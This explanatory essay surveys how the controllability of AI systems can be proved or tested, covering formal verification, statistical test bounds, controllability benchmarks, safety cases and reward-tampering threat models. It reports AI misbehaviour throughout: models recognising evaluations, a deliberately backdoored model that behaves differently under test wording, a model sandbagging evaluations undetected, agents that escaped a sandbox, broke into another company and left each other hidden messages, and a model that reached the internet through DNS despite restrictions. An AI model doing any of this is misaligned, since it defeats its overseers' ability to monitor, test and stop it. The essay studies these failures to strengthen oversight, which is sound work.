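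The proof shows that if the three assumptions are true, the tank will hold at most 96 litres. The AI can't make that statement false, however intelligent it is. But the assumptions come from the world model, and one of them may be wrong. If a storm added 4 litres a minute, the tank could reach 70 + 7 × 5 = 105 litres, even though the proof contained no mistake. The 100-litre limit comes from the specification, and the AI could fill the tank with contaminated water without exceeding that limit.

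According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps with a valid proof will meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 per minute, this minimum is 99.5 percent for five minutes but only about 24 percent for a day of 1,440 minutes. The real chance may be much higher, because an error in the model needn't make the tank overflow. Dividing the day into 288 five-minute plans doesn't raise the minimum by itself, but it helps if somebody compares the model with the weather and the gauge between plans, and opens the drain when they disagree.

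The developer also has to know ε for the plans the AI will actually propose. The model may be accurate for ordinary plans but wrong when the pump runs in short bursts, because the gauge then sticks. An AI that searches thousands of plans for one that passes might settle on short bursts because the model's error lets such a plan pass.

### Provable safety as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this sort of proof is the only way to guarantee control of general AI. They want chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the machine's specification. An AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for general mathematics that has only about 300 lines of code.

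Some of the specifications Dalrymple and colleagues suggest are directly about control. For example, a chip could need a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that whoever issues them could stop every AI system that depends on them by issuing no more. A halt order works only if it reaches the system. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, the agent kept running. With expiring tokens, a broken connection would stop it. But switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can take over.

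The argument that there is no other path has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have a finite number of states. If a safety property has no proof, there must therefore be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if the AI is malicious or a malicious person controls it.
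4. An adversary can fake or manipulate other evidence of safety, so people can fully trust only a proof.

The first two steps are correct for a finite, fully described machine. If the description is incomplete, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms don't exclude a violation. For example, there is no proof that the tank can take 4 litres a minute, but if it stands under a roof, the plan is safe anyway. A proof may also exist but be undiscovered or too long to write down. So Tegmark and Omohundro have shown that a safe, fully described machine has a proof of its safety in principle, but not that people need the proof to control it.

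The fourth step is a good reason to distrust evidence that the AI could have influenced. But people also need evidence that a real chip matches the chip in the proof, and they can't replace all of that evidence with more proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect most powerful deployed systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They would use networks to discover algorithms and then convert these into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success in which an automated tool studied a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program for the algorithm it found. Researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data.

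Tegmark and Omohundro think that conversion need not reduce performance, because the strength of neural networks is in learning and other programs can run just as efficiently. This is plausible for addition, which has a short, exact algorithm, but less clear for a language model, whose abilities may depend on millions of facts and loose associations that no compact program captures.

### Systems built to halt

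A developer can also choose a design that makes questions about behaviour decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from operations that always finish, and combining them only in ways that preserve this property (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). Many ordinary neural networks already always halt, because they have a fixed number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic.

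If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. A computer could run the network on each one and pass the result to a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. This would settle the question eventually, but it could take an enormous amount of time. A 28-by-28 black-and-white picture has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures. Melo and colleagues call this check intractable. They suggest examining whole regions of inputs in which the network follows a single linear rule, though a large network can have far too many regions to check. They also suggest designing systems with something like 2⁸⁰ states rather than 2^1,000,000. Even checking 2⁸⁰ states would take about 38 years on a million computers that each checked a billion states a second.

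Melo and colleagues' more practical idea is to run the judge on each output while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts. This works for any AI that halts, as long as the judge also halts, and nobody has to check every input in advance. But the judge must recognize every output it should reject. It can easily block the command "delete the database", but whether some other command would damage the database depends on facts about the database. A judge that has to catch such commands needs a world model too.

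A system can also do harm even if it halts. A program can delete a database in less than a second, and any other program it has started may keep running after it stops. Melo and colleagues accept that a guarantee of halting doesn't make a system aligned, but only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned. Gumbau Mezquita adds, using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, that no procedure can confirm every property that holds for finite systems of all sizes, although any one fixed system can in principle be checked.

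AI agents can lose the guarantee because they work in loops. A language model may halt after every reply, but the program around it keeps calling it until the job is done, and some jobs may never be done. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps, or give the agent a penalty that grows until it outweighs any reward for continuing. The counter seems much better for control. A counter outside the agent works regardless of the agent's goals, while a growing penalty works only if the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote. A counter also gives people a regular chance to redirect the agent before they start the next run.

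### The gap between the model and the world

The most detailed criticism comes from Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification to look for flaws in the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they had not proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

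He also thinks that proving a given DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting condition. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

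Ammann answers that a model can be useful without being complete. The water tank model leaves out individual raindrops and needs only an upper limit on the rain. A reader of Dickson's post also objected that he had attacked an unnecessarily difficult proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. They do suggest this, but they also want an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against that plan but weak against a machine with a fixed list of forbidden sequences, though such a machine might still make a dangerous virus that nobody has seen before.

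Upper limits are hardest to find for human behavior. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows for a person doing anything after reading a message, the verifier will have to reject almost every message, but a model that allows for fewer reactions may be wrong about how someone will react. This matters for control because an agent that can talk to its overseers may be able to persuade them not to stop it.

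Dickson also thinks that most advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach requires only a bound on the probability of harm. He is right about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write about making harmful actions physically impossible. Dickson would accept rough estimates of the kind that structural engineers make. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show the value of theory. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate is now below 0.4 percent per decade. Since engineers achieved this without formal proofs of safety, the example supports careful calculation more than formal verification.

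Even a system with a guarantee needs monitoring while it runs, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that someone needs to keep checking. One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, approved of monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it "entirely pointless". The critic has a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed", which many people will take to mean that no such assumptions remain.

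Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay in conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. For most machines, a worn pump or a sticking gauge is a more likely problem than an error in current physics.

### Specifying limits and identifying the machine

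Harm has no agreed, exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are borderline, and that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. Control is sometimes easier to specify than harmlessness. An engineer can define exactly what it means for an agent to halt within 60 seconds or write to only one repository, but not what it means to "repair the fault sensibly" or "move to a more urgent fault". For now, it is easier to prove that an agent respects its limits than to prove that people can reliably get it to do what they want.

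Even with a good specification, people have to know that a proof describes the system they are using. Dickson points out that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system in the proof. For physical machines, he expects that outsiders would have to inspect them continually, with access to designs that AI companies would be reluctant to share. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they list designing it among the unsolved problems. Ammann also treats the link between a proof and the real system as an open problem.

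### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help much with models and specifications until it was superintelligent. He was right about the proofs. In 2022, an AI system from Meta could prove 82.6 percent of the theorems in one standard library, all of which people had already proved. As of December 2026, AI systems have written machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The labour that made projects like seL4 expensive should therefore become much cheaper.

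Even when a proof is easy to produce, it shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a verified program that sorts lists, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. The checker will accept a proof for a program that always returns an empty list. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Users would notice this mistake at once, but a missing line in the specification for a power grid might go unnoticed until an unusual fault occurred. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help them find hidden assumptions and awkward cases.

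AI can also help to verify neural networks that control machines. Researchers train a second network to assign a number to every state of the machine. If the machine starts below a certain threshold, its number never increases, and every dangerous state is above the threshold, then the machine can never reach a dangerous state. Finding suitable numbers may be very hard, but a separate program can check these conditions far more easily. Ammann regards the method as promising for systems such as power grids, where a direct proof may be infeasible. The check still requires a model of how the machine moves from one state to the next. Engineers can write such a model for a valve, but they can't write one for how people will respond to an AI's emails.

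### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, and Ammann now directs it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical world with mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

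Ammann explained in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. The first round continues and includes work on the supply of medicines.

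ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress rather than to any failure of its world models. But the change means the programme will provide less evidence than planned about guarantees in the physical world, where Dickson's objections are strongest. ARIA also says that events have disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This is a problem for any gatekeeper, because a proof offers no protection against an AI that somebody runs without a gatekeeper. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide hardware standard, which would need the sort of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely.

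ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can make formal verification practical on a much larger scale. The projects' targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

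## Testing for controllability, and what a passed test shows

When developers can't prove a claim about control, they have to support it with tests. They put the system in a situation, give it an order and record what it does. One failure disproves a claim that the system always stops when told to. A pass shows much less, because the system may behave differently in untested cases.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

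If a system fails in a fraction p of cases and the trials are independent, it will get through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this probability is close to e⁻³, or about 5 percent. After n clean trials, statisticians therefore take 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. This means that a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in about 95 percent or more of tests of n trials, not that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower than 3/n.

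The developer of the software repair agent claimed that it would obey at least 999 halt orders in 1,000. About 3,000 orders without a failure would support that claim, or about 4,750 with one failure. The claim that the agent changes task correctly at least 95 times in 100 needs only 59 trials without a failure. Many developers could run tests of this size.

Release to the public is harder to test for, because the number of uses is so large. Ten thousand clean trials give an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. If people use the system ten million times a day, the test can't rule out about 3,000 failures a day, though the real number may be zero. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials.

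These figures are too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 situations repeated 100 times each, and whether the system fails depends only on the situation. The developer has in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound rises to 3 percent, or 300,000 failures a day. The figures are also too optimistic if the developer tests several versions and chooses one that passes. A version that fails at a rate of 3/n still has a 5 percent chance of passing, so a developer who tests 20 such versions has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that passes.

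### When use differs from the test

The bound also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that training data never cover every situation, so a system's behaviour can change when it meets a new one. Test cases don't cover every situation either. The repair agent might obey every halt order that an engineer types in plain English but ignore one that appears in the middle of a long error log.

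Tests can miss rare triggers even when the sample is fair. If a system misbehaves only in circumstances that come up once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 trials have about a 90 percent chance of missing them. At ten million uses a day, those circumstances will come up about 100 times a day. If the trigger is a date, no earlier test will find it unless the testers change the clock.

If the system can tell a test from real use, the developer learns nothing more about its behaviour in real use by running more trials of the same kind.

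### Estimating what users can get a model to do

Nobody has the equations that control theory would need for a language model, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) estimates controllability by sampling. It treats a conversation as the system. The starting state is an opening prompt, the inputs are the user's later messages, and the output is one measurable property of the model's reply, such as its length. A value of that property is reachable from an opening prompt if some series of messages leads to it within a given number of turns. The model is controllable over a set of values if users can reach all of them from every opening prompt. The experiments relax this requirement to at least 90 percent of opening prompts.

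Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible values into N bins. For example, a formality score from 0 to 1 makes ten bins of width 0.1.
2. From one opening prompt, hold m conversations with randomly chosen requests, and note which bins the replies fall into.
3. Repeat this from k opening prompts, and keep only the bins that turn up every time.

One theorem gives the number of conversations, m. Take a bin that replies hit with probability at least p. All m conversations will miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of the N bins like this is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep that chance below δ, m must be at least

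log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and also at least N. With ten bins, and with p and δ both at 5 percent, the answer is 104 conversations. When Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem by repeated simulation, about 40 would have been enough. With a single bin, the formula gives the 3/n rule again.

The guarantee covers only results that random requests produce fairly often. At these settings, a reply that turns up in one conversation in 1,000 will probably escape notice. Someone worried about such replies can set p to 0.001, but the test then becomes much larger. For eight bins, the formula gives 5,073 conversations. (A worked example in the paper gives 2,204 for the same settings, apparently because of a slip with logarithms.)

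The other theorem gives the number of opening prompts, k. If users can reach a bin from fewer than 90 percent of openings, the probability that it remains in the final set after k random openings is below 0.9^k, so with enough openings few such bins remain. For ten bins and 95 percent confidence overall, the two theorems together require roughly 60 openings with about 200 conversations from each, or about 12,500 in total. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the model works, so both apply even to models that nobody understands.

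A low score may also understate how controllable a model is by Cheng and colleagues' own 90 percent standard. A bin that users can reach from 95 percent of openings ought to count, but with 60 openings the method will usually exclude it because at least one opening fails. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate has no false negatives, but this is true at best for bins that users can reach from every opening.

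They tested three small language models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, in conversations of up to five turns. After each miss, the model received an automatic message describing its error. They also tested several image generators.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a text with a given formality | Without examples in the prompt, no model covered the full range. With five examples, Qwen and Gemma did, but SmolLM didn't. |
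| Write a sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | With five examples, Gemma covered 61 percent of the range, SmolLM 18 percent and Qwen 7 percent. |
| Write a string of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma did best and covered 80 percent of the range. |
| Give an even or an odd number | Qwen was fully controllable. Gemma and SmolLM were not. |
| Draw a given number of objects, from 0 to 20 | The best image generator, FLUX-s, was typically wrong by about 3.5 objects. |

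Cheng and colleagues call controllability "surprisingly fragile", and the table supports that description for these models. Qwen was the best at formality and the worst at word length, so success at one task was a poor guide to success at another. Feedback didn't always help. When a user asked Qwen for a text that was 96.31 percent formal, its second answer scored 99.64. After the user told it in three more rounds that the text was too formal, it gave the same answer again.

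A system that can produce every value may still not produce the one a user requests. Two image generators counted as controllable because they produced every level of colour saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. A user who asks for 30 percent saturation and may get any level doesn't control the result. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure how closely outputs follow requests, and a developer who wants to claim control needs that measurement more than the coverage figure.

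Across versions of Qwen from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, larger models had better coverage and accuracy. But with no examples to follow, even the largest was off by about 0.25 on the formality scale, compared with 0.33 for random answers. The leading models of December 2026 are far more capable than any of these and may find such tasks easy. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't hold for a different mix of requests, different opening prompts or a different measure, so a developer who rewrites an agent's standing instructions has to test it again.

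### Testing whether an agent yields

Li and colleagues tested agents whose task, unlike a request for a formal sentence, conflicted with a restriction or an order to stop. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks, 150 in each of six categories. Each task contains a goal for the agent, a condition that should restrain it, an action it must not complete, and a rule for deciding whether it failed. An agent fails if it continues towards the forbidden result despite the condition.

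They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an agent program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model. The agent failed on 63 percent of them. It failed on 58 percent with a set of publicly available safety add-ons, and on 59 percent with a system that selected its skills automatically. The last two rates are too close to show which safeguard is better. In the worst category, gathering information about internal systems, the agent failed on 93 percent of tasks without safeguards and at least 90 percent with either safeguard.

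In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning or moved to a step that looked safer, but still made progress towards the forbidden result. A tester who read only the agent's replies would have overestimated its obedience. This is a good reason to score what an agent does to files and accounts as well as what it writes.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that contain a conflict, so the 63 percent figure does not estimate how often the agent disobeys in ordinary work. The figure also combines two faults, accepting a harmful job and continuing after an order to stop, and only the second is plainly a failure of control. Li and colleagues also require a controllable agent to work normally when nobody is restraining it, but their experiment did not measure this, so an agent that never did anything would have had a perfect score. The results show that these add-ons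 did little to improve control of this agent, but Li and colleagues did not test a halt that acts on the machines running it.

### Systems that behave alike in every test

A high failure rate at least tells the developer that something is wrong. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies systems that give no such warning. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
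- The system can respond to cues that go with testing, such as the format of a question.
- Two possible systems behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere.

So no test confined to those situations can distinguish the two systems. The proof is short because this conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption. The theorem doesn't show whether real systems come in such pairs, so Santos-Grueiro built some examples.

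One is a simulated world of 10 by 10 squares, in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always line the safe route in the tests, but they appear only half the time in use. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A conditional agent takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

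| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional agent | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The conditional agent did slightly better in the tests. The same kind of calculation that gives 3/n would put its failure rate below about 0.015 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times higher, because the calculation, though correct, applied only to conditions with guardrails.

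Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how large this gap can be. The less the available cues reveal about whether the system is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use. A simpler form of the limit depends on how often an ideal observer, seeing everything the system sees, would correctly guess whether it is in a test or in use when the two are equally likely. If the observer is right 75 percent of the time, as with the guardrails, the failure rates can differ by at most 50 percentage points, and the actual gap was about 48. If the observer is right 51 percent of the time, the gap is at most 2 points.

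This gives testers a target, since they can make their tests more like real use and measure how well anyone can tell the two apart. But the standard is very demanding, because even a gap of 2 percentage points would allow 200,000 extra failures in ten million uses.

In a second example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and "comply" when told that it was deployed. About 1,500 training examples were enough. The model gave the expected answer to every new question, so it would have looked perfectly cautious to a tester who always used the evaluation wording.

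The example proves that ordinary training can produce such a switch, but it doesn't show that this happens when nobody intends it. The switch was also crude. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and in most of the others it gave neither label. He treats this as further evidence that test results depend on surface details. The result also suggests that varying the wording is an easy precaution, since a tester who had done so would soon have noticed something odd.

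### Models that recognise tests

Recent models notice tests without any such training. OpenAI drew on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face to build a new evaluation, which tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards. Astra did so 0 percent of the time.

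If Astra behaves the same way in real use, that is a large improvement. How much the zero shows depends partly on the number of trials. 100 clean trials would leave a bound of 3 percent, and 10,000 would leave a bound of 0.03 percent. It also depends on whether Astra detected that it was being tested. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's (written reasoning is the text a model produces while working towards an answer). Because Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, it may detect tests more often than this text shows. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this weakened its tests.

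When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour could mean that it behaves well generally or only when it knows it is being tested. Repeating the test won't show which explanation is right. Recognising the test doesn't prove that the model would behave worse elsewhere, since a careful employee may know that an exercise is a drill and behave the same way in a real fire.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

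Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that better test design won't help with long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. Michael Cohen explained in an October 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that the main example is an agent that learns by reinforcement to collect as much reward as it can over a long period.

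People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off. An agent that took control of its own reward and stopped anyone from interfering could therefore collect more reward than an agent that stayed under human control. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably try this if it saw a way to succeed.

Cohen assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and acts rationally when it is uncertain. He also assumes that the agent does not rule out in advance that it would benefit from tampering with the source of its reward, that it can experiment with tampering without giving up too much, and that it is possible for it to take control. The assumption that the agent does not rule out a benefit from tampering seems the most open to dispute. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience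 they liked, and that nobody knows what makes them different. Training could conceivably produce an agent that cares about its tasks and has no interest in the reward signal. But a developer would need evidence of that, and the argument about testing concerns whether anyone could get it.

A tester wants to know whether the agent would escape human control if it could. If she gives it a real opportunity to escape, it may do so, and the test will have caused the disaster. But its good behaviour shows nothing if it had no chance to escape. She could fake an opportunity, but this works only if the agent is fooled. An agent that recognises the fake has good reason to behave well until people trust it with real power.

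Cohen expects tricks to work for a while. Researchers could spend years publishing hundreds of papers showing that a technique works on the most advanced agents of the day, but none of that evidence would apply to the first agent that recognises the test. He and his colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources for building them, and make reporting mandatory.

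The class excludes some capable systems. Cohen is much less worried about systems that only imitate people, because better imitation makes them more like people, not more single-minded. He has designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it collects there. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, so the agent gets no reward from events outside. This design would be inconvenient for much commercial work. In 2024 he described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid", mostly imitators with some weak reinforcement learning added. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, so current agents are probably closer to his class.

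The dilemma concerns what an agent would choose to do. Developers can still test equipment that works whatever the agent chooses. For example, OpenAI can halt any long-running program to check that its central halt stops a job within 35 seconds, but this won't show whether a capable agent could disable the halt.

### Weaker versions and gradual release

A developer could try to avoid the dilemma by testing a weaker version of the agent that couldn't do much damage if it escaped. This is sensible if behaviour changes smoothly as ability grows, but the comparison between Sol and Astra gives little support for that. Sol did much worse than Astra on the test of staying within permitted targets, so a prediction from Sol would have been too pessimistic. Sol also mentioned being under evaluation much less often, so a developer who tested only Sol would have underestimated that problem in Astra.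 Weaker versions can show testers what to look for, but these two results are a reason not to use them to certify a stronger one.

An advantage of testing in stages is that the system has real opportunities to misbehave. The repair agent could start with one repository, with every file backed up, and get access to a second one only after several months of good work. If it misbehaves early, the damage is small and the developer learns from it.

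An agent that plans far ahead might behave well in the early stages of testing because misbehaving would lose it the much greater access it expects later. Waiting is also risky for the agent, since the developer may replace it before it gets that access, so an agent that is unsure of a second chance might act early and give itself away. Staged testing works well against carelessness, and against bad aims in an impatient agent. It protects least against a patient agent that expects to stay in use, and at some stage people will still have to give that agent enough power to escape.

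### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to examine how a system reaches its answers. Two systems that behave alike in every test may still use different computations, and Santos-Grueiro proposes recording a model's internal activity along with its inputs and outputs. In the lava world, finding that the agent measures the density of guardrails and uses it to choose a route would be enough to reveal the problem, without anyone seeing the agent fall into the lava.

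A large model's written reasoning is the easiest part of it to examine, and OpenAI uses other AI systems to monitor that reasoning. This evidence has become weaker. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Still, OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the ability to monitor the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

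Interpretability research, which studies a network's weights and internal activity directly, is the obvious candidate for a substitute. Santos-Grueiro thinks that behavioural tests need it, but he doesn't claim that present tools can give firm guarantees. If researchers find a pattern of activity that accompanies good behaviour in tests, they still have to show that it reflects a stable disposition rather than a habit that appears only in tests, which is the same problem that behavioural testing has.

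Researchers also need to know how often their tools miss a hidden switch. To measure this, they need models that certainly contain one, and the simplest way to get such models is to build them, as Santos-Grueiro did with Llama. If a tool finds the switch in 30 out of 30 such models, then by the 3/n rule it may still miss up to about 10 percent of switches of that kind. The 30 successes put no bound on the miss rate for switches that arise unintentionally in training, because nobody knows whether those look the same inside the model.

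## Weighing the evidence and deciding who must prove what

A developer trying to show that people can control a system usually has a proof about a barrier, some test results and a list of limits on how people will use the system. Somebody then has to judge whether this evidence is enough. Engineers in several industries present such evidence as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls a structured, defensible argument. A safety case starts from one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. A careful developer also writes down what would defeat each claim, so that critics know what to look for.

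### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the AI. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers, and defends its assumptions about the setting. Then it splits the system into subsystems, for example an agent and the program that monitors it, and estimates the risk of each causing such an outcome alone. Finally, it considers what the subsystems might do together.

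That last step is easy to neglect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they left each other messages in files on a shared server for software packages, 日本時事新聞 reported.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in a safety case into four kinds. They use "control" to mean barriers and monitoring, which is narrower than the ability to set a system's goals and have them met. Their arguments are about preventing catastrophe, so each only partly supports a claim of control in the broader sense.

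| Kind of argument | Why the system won't cause a catastrophe | What this shows about control |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause one even without restrictions. | Very little, because a weak system may still ignore orders |
| Control measures | Barriers and monitoring would prevent one even if the system tried. | People can contain it, but perhaps not redirect it. |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended. | People can stop it if obeying such orders is part of the intended behaviour. |
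| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe. | Only as much as people can establish about the advisers |

To argue that a system can't cause a catastrophe, a developer asks a red team, people who play attackers, to work out how it could. The team designs simpler tasks that the system would have to master first, and the developer trains the system to do them. If it still fails, it probably can't carry out the real plan. The argument depends on the red team being roughly as inventive as all the system's later users.

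Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the arguments in the order of the table as AI becomes more powerful. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to hack, so it has to rely on barriers, monitoring and the model's good behaviour. The paper rates 16 example arguments by how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and it gives none of them full marks on all three.

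Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, though they list open questions about how to carry out the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether developers comply with future rules for frontier AI, the most capable general systems.

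### A short case for the repair agent

A safety case for the imaginary software repair agent could make the top claim that, for the next three months, the two engineers on duty can restrict version 3 to the faults on its list, and can stop or redirect it, while up to 10 copies run on isolated computers. The test results in the table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
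| The agent can't change files outside its repository. | A proof about the operating system and file programs, and an inspection of the computers that run them | A shared service that the proof doesn't cover |
| A halt order stops every copy within 60 seconds. | 3,000 halts without a failure, with all 10 copies running | A process that a copy has started on another machine |
| The agent changes task when an engineer tells it to. | 59 trials without a failure | Orders in real use that differ from those in the trials |
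| **Weakest step:** the engineers notice when they need to step in. | Drills with 100 planted violations, of which the engineers caught 97 | Harm that builds up through steps that each look acceptable |
| The system stays as it was when the developer tested it. | Locked weights and tools, with an alarm for any change | A change in the kind of work people give it |

The drills contain only violations that the testers thought of, and even a perfect halt is useless if nobody orders it. OpenAI had this problem with a model that worked for long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company paused internal deployment of the model and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. The repair agent's developer could also have an engineer review every change before anyone uses the repaired code, so that the case depends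 less on noticing trouble in time.

Clymer and colleagues allow developers to attach a probability to each claim. If the top claim needs every sub-claim to be true, the chance that at least one sub-claim is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false, whether or not they are independent. Suppose the developer gives four of the sub-claims a 0.1 percent chance of being false and the one about noticing trouble a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 10.4 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the claim about noticing trouble, so another thousand halt trials would hardly improve the case.

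A real safety case failed on 20 September 2026. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an OpenAI research model that had to identify a blog post's author without using the internet. The model found that it could still reach the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

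The first assumption was false. The second held for this run, since the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes. But when OpenAI searched its logs, it found other connections that the monitor had underrated, sometimes because the model had received a useless reply and the monitor counted the attempt as a failure. Staff had also excluded the model's environment from a separate detector for this kind of traffic. Neither assumption covered what would happen after an alert. A person acknowledged the alert in this run within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed.

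### How small the risk should be

Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, that an acceptable risk is a chance of catastrophe below 0.1 percent during the period the safety case covers. By catastrophe they mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. The International Civil Aviation Organization already does this with a grid that plots an event's likelihood against its severity.

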